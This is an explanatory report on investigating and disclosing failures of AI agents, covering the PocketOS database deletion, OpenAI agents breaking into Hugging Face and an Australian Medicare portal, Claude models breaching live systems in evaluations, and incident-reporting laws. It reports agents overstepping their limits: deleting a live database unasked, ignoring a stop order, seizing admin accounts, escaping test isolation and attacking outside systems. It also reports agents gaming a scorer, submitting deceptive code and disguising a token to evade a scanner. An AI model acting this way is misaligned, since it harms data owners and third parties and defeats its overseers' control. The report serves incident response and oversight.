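8. Inform the people affected, starting with what they need to do now. If the repair is slow, this can't wait until the end, and legal deadlines may also require an earlier notice.

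Responders may fail to stop an agent even after detecting a problem. According to OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face attack, a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, two weeks before the break-in. Responders correctly traced the activity to agents taking a hacking test, but the on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop the test. OpenAI now plans to define which behaviours require escalation, who can pause the work and who can approve a restart.

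For the third step, typing "stop" into the session is not enough. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, PocketOS founder Jer Crane recounts an earlier case in which a Cursor user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING". The agent acknowledged the instruction and then ran more commands. Crane writes that a Cursor employee publicly admitted a critical bug.

### How this differs from an ordinary outage

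An agent can finish doing damage before anyone reads the alarm. PocketOS lost its database in nine seconds, so a quick response could only have prevented further harm. When an agent is still running, a slow response gives it time to do more damage. On 19 July, an alert at OpenAI went off at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the tests at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, according to OpenAI, agents read 956 stored secrets and created a new administrator account. An alarm that automatically pauses the agent would shorten this delay, but false alarms would interrupt harmless work.

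Credentials can still work after the session that used them ends. OpenAI revoked the agents' credentials on 5 July and rebuilt the internal service that the agents had taken over. Two weeks later, agents in a separate test run found key material that earlier agents had left in shared storage and used it to become administrators again. Responders then removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. A team therefore has to revoke the token it gave its agent and also look for credentials that the agent found, copied, created or published.

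Other agents may still be running. OpenAI reported on 23 July that it had shut down all work involving the model family behind the attack, but it found and stopped another version on 29 July. A list of running agents that records which session started each one would make the remaining agents quicker to find.

After an agent causes damage, it is safer to have a fresh session with read-only access propose a repair and a person run it than to ask the same agent to fix it. The agent's session still holds the commands it ran, but it may also hold the misunderstanding that led to the damage. Mahmoud Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, writes that agents tend to keep going after a mistake and sometimes make things worse. He gives no figures, and he works for Railway, which hosted PocketOS's database and sells its own agent. His advice is still sensible, because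 a hasty repair can overwrite the evidence, as well as data that an engineer could have recovered.

### The PocketOS deletion of April 2026

According to Crane, an agent in Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a test copy of the system. It ran into a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a volume, the cloud disk on which a database stores its data. The agent searched for an access token and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web domains, but it also allowed deletions. A single request to Railway deleted the live database and the backups that Crane could see.

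The deletion happened on Friday 24 April. Crane says it happened on a Friday afternoon, the day after a Railway announcement of 23 April, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1469* gives the same date. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* reproduces Crane's post with the date 25 April, which is probably why some reports date the deletion a day too late.

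Reports also differ on how much data came back, partly because they describe different days. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell Crane whether it could recover anything. By then he had restored a three-month-old backup. His customers were working again, but with large gaps in their records. On the Saturday morning, people had arrived to collect cars from rental businesses that no longer had their bookings. Crane spent the day helping reconstruct those bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.

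On 27 April, Crane posted that Railway had recovered the data. Abdelwahab says the customer has "all their data", and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* describes the restoration as "apparently in full". Neither gives a count of records. The AI-generated text in OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* mentions a 30-hour outage and "significant data loss" but not the recovery. The 30-hour figure appears to come from Crane's post, where it is how long he had waited for an answer from Railway, not how long the outage lasted. An incident record should therefore list recent data as missing for about three days and all of it as recovered, according to Railway. Any bookings customers entered into the old copy during those three days would still have needed merging with the recovered data.

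Crane believed his recent backups were gone because Railway's documentation said that wiping a volume deletes its backups. Abdelwahab explains that Railway also keeps off-site copies for disasters and that the deletion had made backups look unavailable in the dashboard. These copies may not help with every deletion. In a thread on Railway's support forum, *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, another customer asked for the same recovery after deleting data inside a database. The customer was told that Railway could recover PocketOS because the agent had deleted the whole volume, and that this case was very different. An agent that deletes one table could therefore cause a loss harder to reverse than PocketOS's.

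| Stage | Safeguard that could have acted | Situation on 24 April |
|---|---|---|
| The agent meets the credential mismatch | A rule to stop and ask | Crane had set safety rules, but the agent went ahead |
| It searches for a token | No tokens in files the agent can read | The token was in a readable file |
| It uses the token | A token that cannot delete volumes | The token gave access to the whole account |
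| It sends the request | Approval in the harness, or limits on network access | Nobody has published the harness settings |
| Railway receives the request | A confirmation that the agent cannot complete itself | None |
| Railway deletes the volume | A delay during which the owner can undo the deletion | 48 hours in the dashboard, none for requests like the agent's |
| The owner looks for a backup | A separate copy that the owner can find and restore | Crane could restore only the three-month-old copy |

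Crane says that Railway's tokens cannot be limited by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab replies that Railway offers narrower tokens, including ones limited to a single project or environment, but admits that the process did not make the right choice obvious. Crane needed the token to manage domains, presumably for the live service, so even a token limited to the live environment might have allowed the agent to delete the live volume. A token that could change only domains would have prevented the deletion, but Abdelwahab does not list one among the three types he describes.

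The delay is probably the most useful safeguard in the table, because it works regardless of what the agent misunderstood or which token it finds. Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to requests like the one the agent sent. The delay protects only owners who notice the deletion in time, but a missing live database is hard to overlook.

### Three kinds of cause and the evidence that tests them

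Ezell and colleagues trace an incident from the agent's error back to contextual and system factors, and they identify the information an investigator needs to test each kind of cause. The system factors include the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions to the model.

The agent's own mistakes, called cognitive errors, can occur at four points. An agent adding payments to a website might overlook code that already handles part of the job (observation), misunderstand what a subscription involves (understanding), build its own form for card numbers when a safer one exists (decision-making), or forget to handle errors in the code it writes (action execution). The categories describe the agent's behaviour and don't assume that it thinks like a person.

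Different records test different causes. The system prompt, the harness logs and the history of recent changes help to test system factors. The user's request, the outside data and the state of each tool help with contextual factors. The agent's actions and written reasoning can bear on all three kinds. For PocketOS, the public evidence covers some of these much better than others:

| Factor | Possible cause | Information that would test it | Public evidence |
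|---|---|---|---|
| System | The safety rules didn't mention cloud deletions | The full system prompt and project rules | The one system rule the agent quoted covers only git commands |
| System | Cursor's protection against destructive commands failed to recognise the request | Harness version, settings and logs | None |
| Contextual | The token had more access than its purpose required | Token settings and the file that contained it | Crane and Abdelwahab agree |
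| Contextual | The staging and live systems shared a volume | The state of both systems before the deletion | The agent raised the possibility afterwards |
| Understanding | The agent assumed that the deletion would affect only staging | The trace up to the deletion | The agent's later explanation |
| Decision-making | The agent didn't ask before deleting | The trace and the user's request | Crane and Abdelwahab agree that nobody requested a deletion |

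The first row affects how a team should classify the event. The deletion was clearly unauthorised, because nobody had asked for it. It is less clear whether it was also a permission violation. The one system rule the agent quoted prohibits "destructive/irreversible git commands", and a request to a cloud provider is not a git command. The agent also quoted what appears to be an instruction never to guess, and wrote that it had guessed. The classification depends on where that instruction came from and on the rest of the rules. Crane says the agent's description of the rules was consistent with Cursor's documentation and his own project rules, but his post does not reproduce them in full.

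Action execution is the only kind of mistake that the public record makes unlikely, because the request was valid and Railway carried it out as specified. Training the agent to write more accurate commands would therefore not have saved the database.

Ezell and colleagues found a similar gap in their own example. In 2025, security researchers showed that a malicious email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, reveal private data. Public advisories identified weak filtering and the hostile email as factors, but did not establish whether Copilot had mistaken the instructions hidden in the email for the user's or had recognised them as malicious and followed them anyway. To find out, investigators would need the prompts, outputs and reasoning from the session. Ezell and colleagues therefore want developers to keep full logs and give investigators secure access to them, even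 if the published report contains only a redacted version.

### Why the agent's "confession" is weak evidence

Crane asked the agent why it had made the deletion. The agent wrote that it had guessed instead of checking and had violated every principle it was given. Crane treats this answer as an admission "on the record".

Like the Replit agent's claim that it had panicked, this text came only after the user asked for a reason. A plausible apology would fit that request whether or not it described what had led to the deletion. Ezell and colleagues point out that even the reasoning a model writes before it acts does not always reflect the process that produced the action. An explanation written afterwards is even weaker evidence of that process.

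The confession is a useful source of hypotheses. The agent said it had assumed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked whether the two environments shared the volume. An investigator can search the trace for any command that displayed the volume's environment. If the agent had already seen that the volume belonged to the live system, that part of the confession is wrong. If the trace contains no such command, the confession is consistent with it, but the investigator still can't be sure that a mistaken assumption caused the deletion.

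An investigator could also give the same trace to fresh copies of the model and ask half of them why the deletion was a mistake and the other half why it was reasonable. If both groups produce equally confident explanations, the wording of the question probably shaped the answer.

### Blameless postmortems and regression tests

Many engineering teams write blameless postmortems, in which they assume that people acted reasonably on what they knew and look for what allowed the mistake to cause harm. They do this because engineers who expect punishment leave out details that investigators need. This concern remains when an agent made the mistake, since the engineer who stored the token or approved the command could still lose their job. Concluding that the agent was careless is also as inadequate as concluding that the engineer was, because neither explains why one request could delete a database.

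A blameless postmortem should still examine the products involved. If a model tends to search for credentials when it gets stuck, the postmortem should report this as a cause, because the vendor may be able to fix it. The postmortem should also contain a timeline with clock times, the measured harm, the evidence for each cause, and a list of repairs, each with an owner and a deadline.

The public accounts of PocketOS fall short of this. Crane's post focuses on the failings of Cursor and Railway, and he had already contacted lawyers when he wrote it. Abdelwahab explains Railway's part and promotes its newer products for agents. When Tom's Hardware reported the recovery, it had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic, the two companies best placed to explain the agent's behaviour. Neither Crane nor Abdelwahab published the full trace.

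A regression test recreates the conditions of an old failure to check whether it happens again. Two such tests are needed for the PocketOS case. The first tests the infrastructure. It uses the domain token to try to delete a disposable volume, which should fail, and then restores a backup, which should succeed. A team can run this test every day and get a clear pass or fail.

The second tests the agent by giving it a mismatched credential, a fake token in an unrelated file and a simulated cloud service, then counting how often it tries to delete something. One run without an attempt is little evidence that the agent won't try in another. If it attempts the deletion in 5% of runs, the team needs 59 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one attempt. Changing the names and details between runs makes it less likely that the agent passes only because it recognises the test.

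OpenAI built such an evaluation after the Hugging Face attack to measure how often a model compromises infrastructure during the same hacking test. It found that the rate can fall more than 100-fold when the model runs with ChatGPT's production harness and system prompt. The remaining risk depends on the starting rate. If that rate were 10%, a 100-fold drop would still leave one run in 1,000 compromising infrastructure, which matters to a company that launches tens of thousands of agents.

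### Who discovered what in the Hugging Face attack

The agents were taking a test in which they had to exploit known software weaknesses. OpenAI ran the test without the usual protections, in an environment it intended to isolate from the internet. The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's technical report.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using an improvised message board and notices forbidden internet access |
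| 27 June | Responders investigate an alert and let the test continue |
| 5 July | After an outage, OpenAI finds that agents have taken administrative control of an internal service, takes it offline and preserves its storage |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes the tests |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who is behind it |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its own data is affected |
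| 19 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to begin stopping the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and the two companies match their evidence |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role |

Hugging Face detected and contained the attack on its own. According to the cybersecurity news site The Record, Hugging Face recognised the attacker as an autonomous AI agent and reported the intrusion to law enforcement. OpenAI discovered its connection to the attack almost by accident. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) notes in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials OpenAI had found, and learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them.

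Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warnings. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner. It also reports that on 5 and 6 July, the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board or understand its importance, although another team had seen one in May. The people deciding whether to restart the tests lacked much of the relevant information that the company already had.

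### What METR and Redwood Research could see

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the outside review. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They received about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the main message board. They also had access to OpenAI's researchers and interviewed nine of them in some depth.

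METR could not run the internal research model that accounted for about 95% of the agents in the attack. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes this model as similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had locked it down and said that its own researchers couldn't use it either. This contained the danger, but it also prevented METR from replaying a session with one condition changed, which is one of the best ways to test a suspected cause.

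OpenAI chose the seven questions the review covered, which did not include how the behaviour arose in training, how well the safeguards worked or how OpenAI handled its own investigation. Fortune (2026) gives the period under review as 7 to 13 July. METR says the formal scope began on 26 June, but almost all transcripts it read dated from 7 July or later. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the review. METR says that, except where its report notes otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions.

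METR took no payment, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. It stands by its findings but acknowledges that it did not want to discourage other companies from inviting outside investigators, and that this influenced some of its wording and redactions.

To test whether the evidence was complete, METR picked 100 messages at random from the message board and looked for the agent that had written each one. It estimates that its transcripts contain a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. OpenAI saved a copy of the board on 20 July, after agents had gained administrative control of the system that stored the messages. METR thinks it unlikely that agents altered them but can't rule it out. A team could reduce this risk by preserving evidence before it finishes investigating.

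The transcripts were too long for three people to read, so METR had GPT-5.6 Sol analyse most of them. Another copy of the same model had taken part in the attack. METR found that the AI analysts made mistakes and often adopted the viewpoint of the agents they studied. One analyst summarised a deceptive code submission without making clear that it was deceptive. A second analyst, asked to review the case, suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, partly because other agents had approved the submission. METR saw no sign of deliberate lying but was not confident that it would have noticed. Using another developer's model for some of the analysis would have been a useful check.

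### Where the accounts differ

Accounts differ mainly on the agents' motive. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that the agents were looking for answers to their test in Hugging Face's data and might not have considered this cheating. METR concludes that they were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Agents had already found a way to produce the required answers, but expected the scorer to check how they had obtained them as well. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve in the intended way. METR also found that some agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and joined it anyway.

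METR's reading is more convincing because it draws on the agents' messages and reasoning, although the same AI analysts selected much of that material. The right repair depends on which reading is correct. If the agents were trying to get the answers, OpenAI could make a repeat less likely by keeping the answers out of their reach. If they were trying to fool the scorer, removing the impossible tasks and telling the agents how the scoring works would help more.

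The accounts agree that the agents were trying to pass a test, not to harm Hugging Face. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's postmortem, told Fortune that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Their goal does not reduce the harm, since they still took credentials and private code.

METR did not see OpenAI's technical report before publication and did not check its claims. The evidence for the missed warnings in May and June and for the intrusion into OpenAI's own systems on 19 July therefore comes mostly from OpenAI, although the company says outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, helped validate key findings. According to The Decoder, METR had already called in July for AI companies to log such incidents routinely and to have independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the company's own investigation.

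## Who must be told about a failure, and when

People affected by an agent's failure often need to be told before the postmortem is finished. A customer may be relying on a damaged record, and an organisation whose system the agent entered may not know that anything happened. These parties also have evidence that the team running the agent lacks, so the team has to collect information from them as well as notify them.

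### From the team outwards

| Party | What it needs to know | Evidence it may hold |
|---|---|---|
| Team that ran the agent | What changed, which credential the agent used, whether it is still running | The user's request, project rules, system logs |
| Agent's vendor | Harness version, permission settings, exact tool calls | Harness code, server logs, similar reports from other customers |
| Model developer | Model version, instructions, trace | Training records, test results, sometimes reasoning that users cannot see |
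| Affected customers | Which data are missing or exposed, what to do now | Payments, emails and calendars that can help rebuild lost records |
| Third parties whose systems the agent touched | Times, accounts used, files read or written, credentials taken | Server logs of what the agent did there |
| Regulators | The facts that the law lists, and later the cause | Reports from other companies |

The vendor and the model developer are often different companies, as Cursor and Anthropic were in the PocketOS case. A customer who reports a deletion to the vendor can't assume that the developer will hear about it. Generally, no law requires an ordinary business to report an agent's mistake to either company. The EU's AI Act will require organisations that use high-risk systems to tell the provider about serious incidents, but few coding agents are likely to qualify as high-risk.

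A contract can fill this gap by requiring the vendor to preserve a session's logs on the day the customer asks, hand over the trace, and warn all its customers if it finds that the agent can exceed its permissions. The customer should send the request to preserve logs first, because the vendor may delete them on a schedule. Pustozerova and colleagues note that the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI acknowledges that nobody can reconstruct an incident purely in retrospect.

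The first notice should contain facts the recipient can act on. If an agent broke into an outside system, the system's owner needs to know when the agent had access, which accounts it used, which files and credentials it accessed, and whom to call. The owner can fix the security hole without knowing why the agent broke in. The sender should also list what it has not yet checked, so that the recipient doesn't assume those areas were unaffected.

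### Duties specific to AI

Four sets of rules require reports specifically about AI incidents. They apply to companies that provide AI systems or train the most powerful models, and most of their reporting triggers involve severe harm.

| Law | Trigger | Who reports | To whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | A high-risk system leads to a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | The system's provider | National market surveillance authority or, for some systems, the EU's AI Office | 15 days after becoming aware; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement |
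| EU AI Act, Article 55 | A serious incident involving a general-purpose model with "systemic risk", the EU's category for the most powerful models | The model's provider | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code of Practice |
| California, SB 53 | Death or injury from stolen model weights or loss of control of a model, catastrophic harm, or certain deception by a model | Companies that train the largest models | California's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if death or serious injury is imminent |
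| New York, RAISE Act | Critical safety incidents, defined much as in California | Developers of the largest models | A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services | 72 hours after determining that an incident occurred |

As of December 2026, all of these laws apply except New York's, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. Article 55 has applied since August 2025, California's law since 1 January 2026, and Article 73 since 2 August 2026. Article 73 will probably produce few reports, though, until the delayed high-risk requirements take effect in December 2027 and August 2028.

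The high-risk category covers uses such as hiring, credit decisions and the safety of critical infrastructure. An agent that writes software for a shop is not high-risk, but one that controls safety functions in a power network might be. Under Article 75(1a), providers report to the AI Office instead of a national authority if they built the system on their own general-purpose model. OpenAI would therefore send a report about a high-risk version of Codex to the AI Office, while a vendor using another company's model would report to a national authority.

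Companies can use the voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply with Article 55. Pustozerova and colleagues describe its Commitment 9 as the most operationally detailed EU instrument on incident reporting. It gives companies two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. Companies that sign the Code also promise updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. A draft of the Code called for a root cause analysis, but Ezell and colleagues found that the EU had not described how to conduct one or what evidence to use.

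California's threshold for catastrophic harm is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The deception trigger is the only reporting trigger a coding agent could plausibly meet without hurting anyone. It applies when a model deceives its own developer to get around controls or monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, except in a test designed to provoke such deception. The OpenAI model that split an access token into disguised fragments to get past a scanner comes close to this description. But the developer judges whether such behaviour raised catastrophic risk, and it has an interest in concluding that it did not.

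### Laws that apply whatever the tool

Older laws on data protection and cybersecurity apply whether an agent, an engineer or a faulty script caused the failure. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a controller is the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data, and a processor handles that data for the controller.

| Law | Trigger | Who reports | To whom | Deadline |
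|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, controllers | Loss, alteration or unauthorised disclosure of personal data, unless a risk to people is unlikely | The controller | Data protection authority, and the people affected if the risk to them is high | 72 hours after becoming aware, where feasible; people without undue delay |
| GDPR, processors | Any personal data breach | The processor | The controller | Without undue delay |
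| EU NIS2 Directive | A significant incident at a covered organisation, usually a medium-sized or large one in a listed sector | The organisation | National cyber-response team or authority | Early warning in 24 hours, notification in 72, final report a month later |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | An actively exploited vulnerability in a digital product, or a severe incident affecting its security | The manufacturer | National cyber-response team and the EU's cybersecurity agency | Early warning in 24 hours, notification in 72, final report later |
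| California breach law | An unauthorised person acquires certain unencrypted personal data | The business that owns the data | Affected residents, and the attorney general if there are more than 500 | Residents within 30 days of discovery; attorney general within 15 days after that notice |
| US securities rules | A material cybersecurity incident | A listed company | The public, through a filing | 4 business days after deciding that it is material |

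The Cyber Resilience Act's reporting duties began on 11 September 2026 and could cover a harness that users install on their own computers. If so, the vendor might have to report a flaw that attackers are using to hijack its agent. It is less clear whether the vendor would have to report an agent's misjudgement that involved no attacker or security flaw. The GDPR's deadline may change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending it to 96 hours and requiring notification only when the risk to people is high.

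These deadlines start at different moments. Under the securities rules, the four days begin only when the company decides that the incident is material, although it may not unreasonably delay that decision. The GDPR deadline starts when the controller becomes "aware" of a breach, which European data protection authorities take to mean reasonably certain that personal data has been compromised. A team therefore needs to record when it first suspected a breach, when it became reasonably certain and when it decided how serious the breach was. The GDPR lets a controller send missing details later, and Article 73 of the EU AI Act allows an incomplete first report, so an unfinished investigation is rarely a good reason to miss a deadline.

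### One deleted database

Suppose a 12-person company in Ireland takes bookings for music lessons. At 9.00 on a Monday, its coding agent deletes the live database, which holds the names, email addresses and bookings of 8,000 customers. The staff notice at 9.20. By the afternoon they have restored a backup made at 2.00 that morning, but seven hours of bookings are lost.

The AI-specific duties probably do not apply. The booking system is not high-risk, and the model's developer would have to report under Article 55 only if the loss amounted to serious harm, which it almost certainly does not. The loss is also far below the thresholds in California and New York. The agent's vendor and the model's developer might never learn of it unless the company told them.

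The GDPR applies, because losing personal data counts as a breach even if nobody outside the company saw it. Whether the company has to notify anyone depends on how the loss could affect its customers. If it does have to, it has until about 9.20 on Thursday.

| Version of the case | Likely data-protection duty | Other duties to check |
|---|---|---|
| Staff rebuild the missing bookings from confirmation emails and no customer suffers | Document the breach internally | Any promise to tell customers about outages |
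| The bookings are gone for good, and customers lose lessons they paid for | Probably notify the authority within 72 hours | Refunds and contract terms |
| The agent had also copied the database to a public website | Notify the authority, and tell customers if the risk to them is high | US state laws, if the company has customers there and the data are of a covered kind |
| The company runs the database for independent music schools | Tell the schools without undue delay, even if the risk seems low | Contract deadlines, which may be shorter than 72 hours |

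In the last version, the company is a processor, so it must tell the schools about the failure even if it considers the risk small. The schools have to make that judgement. Many software companies are in this position, very likely including those that, like PocketOS, hold bookings for other businesses.

NIS2 usually does not apply to a company this small. California's breach law, like many US state laws, applies when someone has acquired data, so it would not cover a deletion alone. An American company with no European customers could lose the same database and owe notice only under its contracts. Its insurer may also require prompt notice.

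Even when the company has to notify the data protection authority, its report may not add to any count of AI-related incidents. The GDPR requires the company to describe the breach, the number of people affected, the likely consequences and the response, but not to disclose whether an AI agent was involved.

### The Medicare portal

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) reproduces much of OpenAI's explanation. The company was training and evaluating an internal model without the full safeguards of its public products, and had asked it to research government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions. The model was supposed to use published statistics, but it found a way to run commands on the server, retrieved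 internal files, and wrote files of its own.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* gives the fullest chronology of the response, based on almost 100 pages of government emails and text messages released to parliament in November. Services Australia, the agency in the table, runs the portal.

| Australian date, 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal, after failing to get non-public data from another health agency |
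| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the access |
| 10 September, 2.42am | OpenAI emails Services Australia |
| 11 September, 2.12pm | The agency's cybersecurity team first sees the email |
| 15 September | Staff confirm the vulnerability, inform Australia's signals intelligence agency and take the portal offline |
| 19 September | The Prime Minister's office and the AI Safety Institute are among those who learn of the breach |

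The 84 days in Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* run from 18 June to 10 September. That count seems to combine the American date of the break-in with the Australian date of the email. The interval was just under 83 days in either time zone.

The figure also combines two separate delays. OpenAI took up to 54 days to discover the break-in, which it found only while reviewing old sessions after the Hugging Face attack. According to Information Age, that review covered billions of evaluation and training runs, so some delay is understandable. OpenAI then waited at least 29 more days before telling the agency. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that the company attributed the second delay to "validating and investigating the facts". That is a weak excuse, because Services Australia had the server logs and could have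 helped validate them.

OpenAI also chose a poor channel. It emailed a public mailbox for security tip-offs, which attracts hoaxes and was checked once a day. The email went unread for almost 36 hours. Staff then took another four days to confirm the flaw and shut the portal, so the agency caused part of the delay. Staff might have moved faster if someone from OpenAI had phoned the agency's security chief and explained that an OpenAI model had already used the flaw.

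The content of the notice mattered too. OpenAI's security team wrote on 10 September that it had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials. A ministerial briefing of 18 September repeated this and rated the incident "low impact". Ten days later, OpenAI published *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), apologising for the access and for its response. IT-Online's excerpts show that by then OpenAI was listing credentials among the material the model had retrieved. Anyone who relied on the first notice might have left those credentials working. OpenAI still says that the model did not access individual patient records.

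It isn't clear that any reporting law required OpenAI to tell Australia. The country's privacy law requires notice of breaches likely to cause people serious harm, but the duty falls on the organisation that holds the personal information. OpenAI also found no sign that the agent had reached any personal information. According to the ministerial briefing, the breach had no regulatory implications. The government has since set up a taskforce to examine whether anyone committed an offence and whether existing law is adequate.

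Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry in October that "it is better to inform, even with partial information". The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that the company now promises to notify affected parties immediately and is reviewing its agents' tests going back to November 2025. Kwon also said OpenAI would support mandatory reporting of breaches.

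### Anthropic's breaches

Anthropic had a similar problem and responded faster once it knew. Its report *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how Claude models broke into the live systems of three organisations during hacking exercises built by Irregular. The prompts told Claude that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

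Anthropic began looking for break-ins by its own agents on Thursday 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face attack. It stopped its cyber evaluations the same day, identified all three incidents by Friday and notified the organisations on Monday. When it published its account on 30 July, it had reached two of the three organisations. Neither had detected the intrusion, so a company that relied on victims' complaints would have missed both incidents.

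It can also be hard to identify everyone affected. In one of the incidents, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public registry of Python software, where it stayed for about an hour and ran on 15 systems. One of those systems belonged to a security company that Claude had never heard of. Anthropic notified PyPI and gave it technical details for recognising the attack. When an agent publishes something harmful, notifying the operator of the service where it appeared may be the quickest way to reach unknown victims.

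Anthropic's first search covered 141,006 evaluation runs but missed a set of transcripts from other runs that also had internet access. In August, while collecting transcripts for METR, Anthropic found a fourth incident, which had happened in January. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases of similar severity.

Anthropic also revised its explanation. In July it described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, partly because Claude had said the systems were simulated. After testing how the models reacted to altered evidence, it concluded that their reasoning had been biased towards believing the systems were simulated and that they had acted recklessly. It acknowledged that it should not have made such strong claims based on what Claude said it believed.

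The description of the harm also grew. The July account of one attack mentioned stolen credentials and access to several hundred rows of production data. The later assessment added that the model had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. Anthropic may have told the victim this earlier in private, but the difference between the two public versions shows why a first notice needs follow-ups. The additions don't mean Anthropic should have waited, because the victims could change their passwords without knowing how Claude had reasoned.

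### Two delays to measure

Time to discovery runs from the agent's first unauthorised action to the moment someone at the responsible company recognises it. Time to notification runs from that recognition to the first notice sent to the affected party. The table uses the dates the two companies have made public.

| Case | Time to discovery | Time to notification | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Medicare portal | Up to 54 days | At least 29 days | 83 days |
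| Anthropic, earliest of the first three incidents | 85 to 114 days, since the exact date in April is not public | 3 days | 88 to 117 days |
| Anthropic, fourth incident | At least 182 days | Not public | Not public |

OpenAI took almost ten times as long as Anthropic to tell the affected organisation after finding the break-in, but it would appear to have done better if a regulator compared only the total time from break-in to notification. Better monitoring and a complete list of environments with internet access would shorten the time to discovery, while a named person with authority to contact outsiders would shorten the time from discovery to notification.

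Time to discovery can be measured only for incidents that someone has found. When a company searches its old logs more thoroughly, it tends to find older incidents, and its average gets longer. Anthropic's longest known delay rose from at most 114 days to at least 182 because the company kept searching. A company should therefore publish how far back it searched and what share of sessions it covered, and group incidents by when they happened.

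A company can shorten its reported time to notification by declaring a late discovery date. To prevent this, the time should be measured from the first record in which anyone identified the access as unauthorised, even if the investigation continued for weeks. The incident report should also list separately when the recipient acknowledged the notice. In the Medicare case, this would show that the notice sat in the mailbox for a day and a half.

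A 72-hour target for the first notice seems reasonable, since Anthropic managed it over a weekend. If OpenAI had applied that target from 12 August, it would have told Services Australia by 15 August, 26 days earlier than it did.

Notifying the victim and notifying the public also need separate deadlines. In September, OpenAI introduced a voluntary system for publishing cases of model misbehaviour, described in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. According to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*, the company aims to publish simple cases within 6 business days and those needing minor investigation within 12. It set no fixed timetable for complex cases, including those where it may have to notify a third party. Leaving the date open can be sensible for publication, since announcing a flaw before its owner has fixed it could invite other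 attacks. But it would be a poor rule for private notice, because the cases with no timetable are the ones in which an outsider most needs to know.

### Whether near misses should count

Regulators, like individual teams, see too few serious accidents to learn from those alone, which is one reason to lower the threshold for reporting. In 2026, OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face prompted Anthropic to search its own records, and within two days Anthropic had found three break-ins that nobody else had noticed. Most of the thresholds in the AI laws would not have required OpenAI's disclosure, because nobody died and the damage was far below a billion dollars. If companies had to share milder cases, others might find the same misconfiguration before an agent exploited it.

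A high threshold also lets companies leave events out of the count by how they define them. NDTV's *Ignored Orders, Concealed Mistakes* reports that OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German wiki in the spring and that the company knew but did not disclose it. OpenAI later said that this was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported. It then promised criteria for unauthorised activity short of a breach. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* quotes OpenAI as saying that no industry-wide standard exists for such disclosures.

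The most obvious objection is the burden of reporting. The music-lesson company could lose a day of work writing up an event that harmed nobody. This is a good argument for exempting small users, but a weaker one for exempting companies that already monitor millions of sessions.

Reports can also expose victims' names, unfixed flaws, code and customer data. Anthropic withheld most of its transcripts to protect the organisations its models had attacked. Pustozerova and colleagues add that nobody has settled what incident reports are for. A regulator who wants to reproduce a failure needs far more confidential detail than one who only wants to know how often it happens, and a company that expects the report to be used in court will write it more cautiously.

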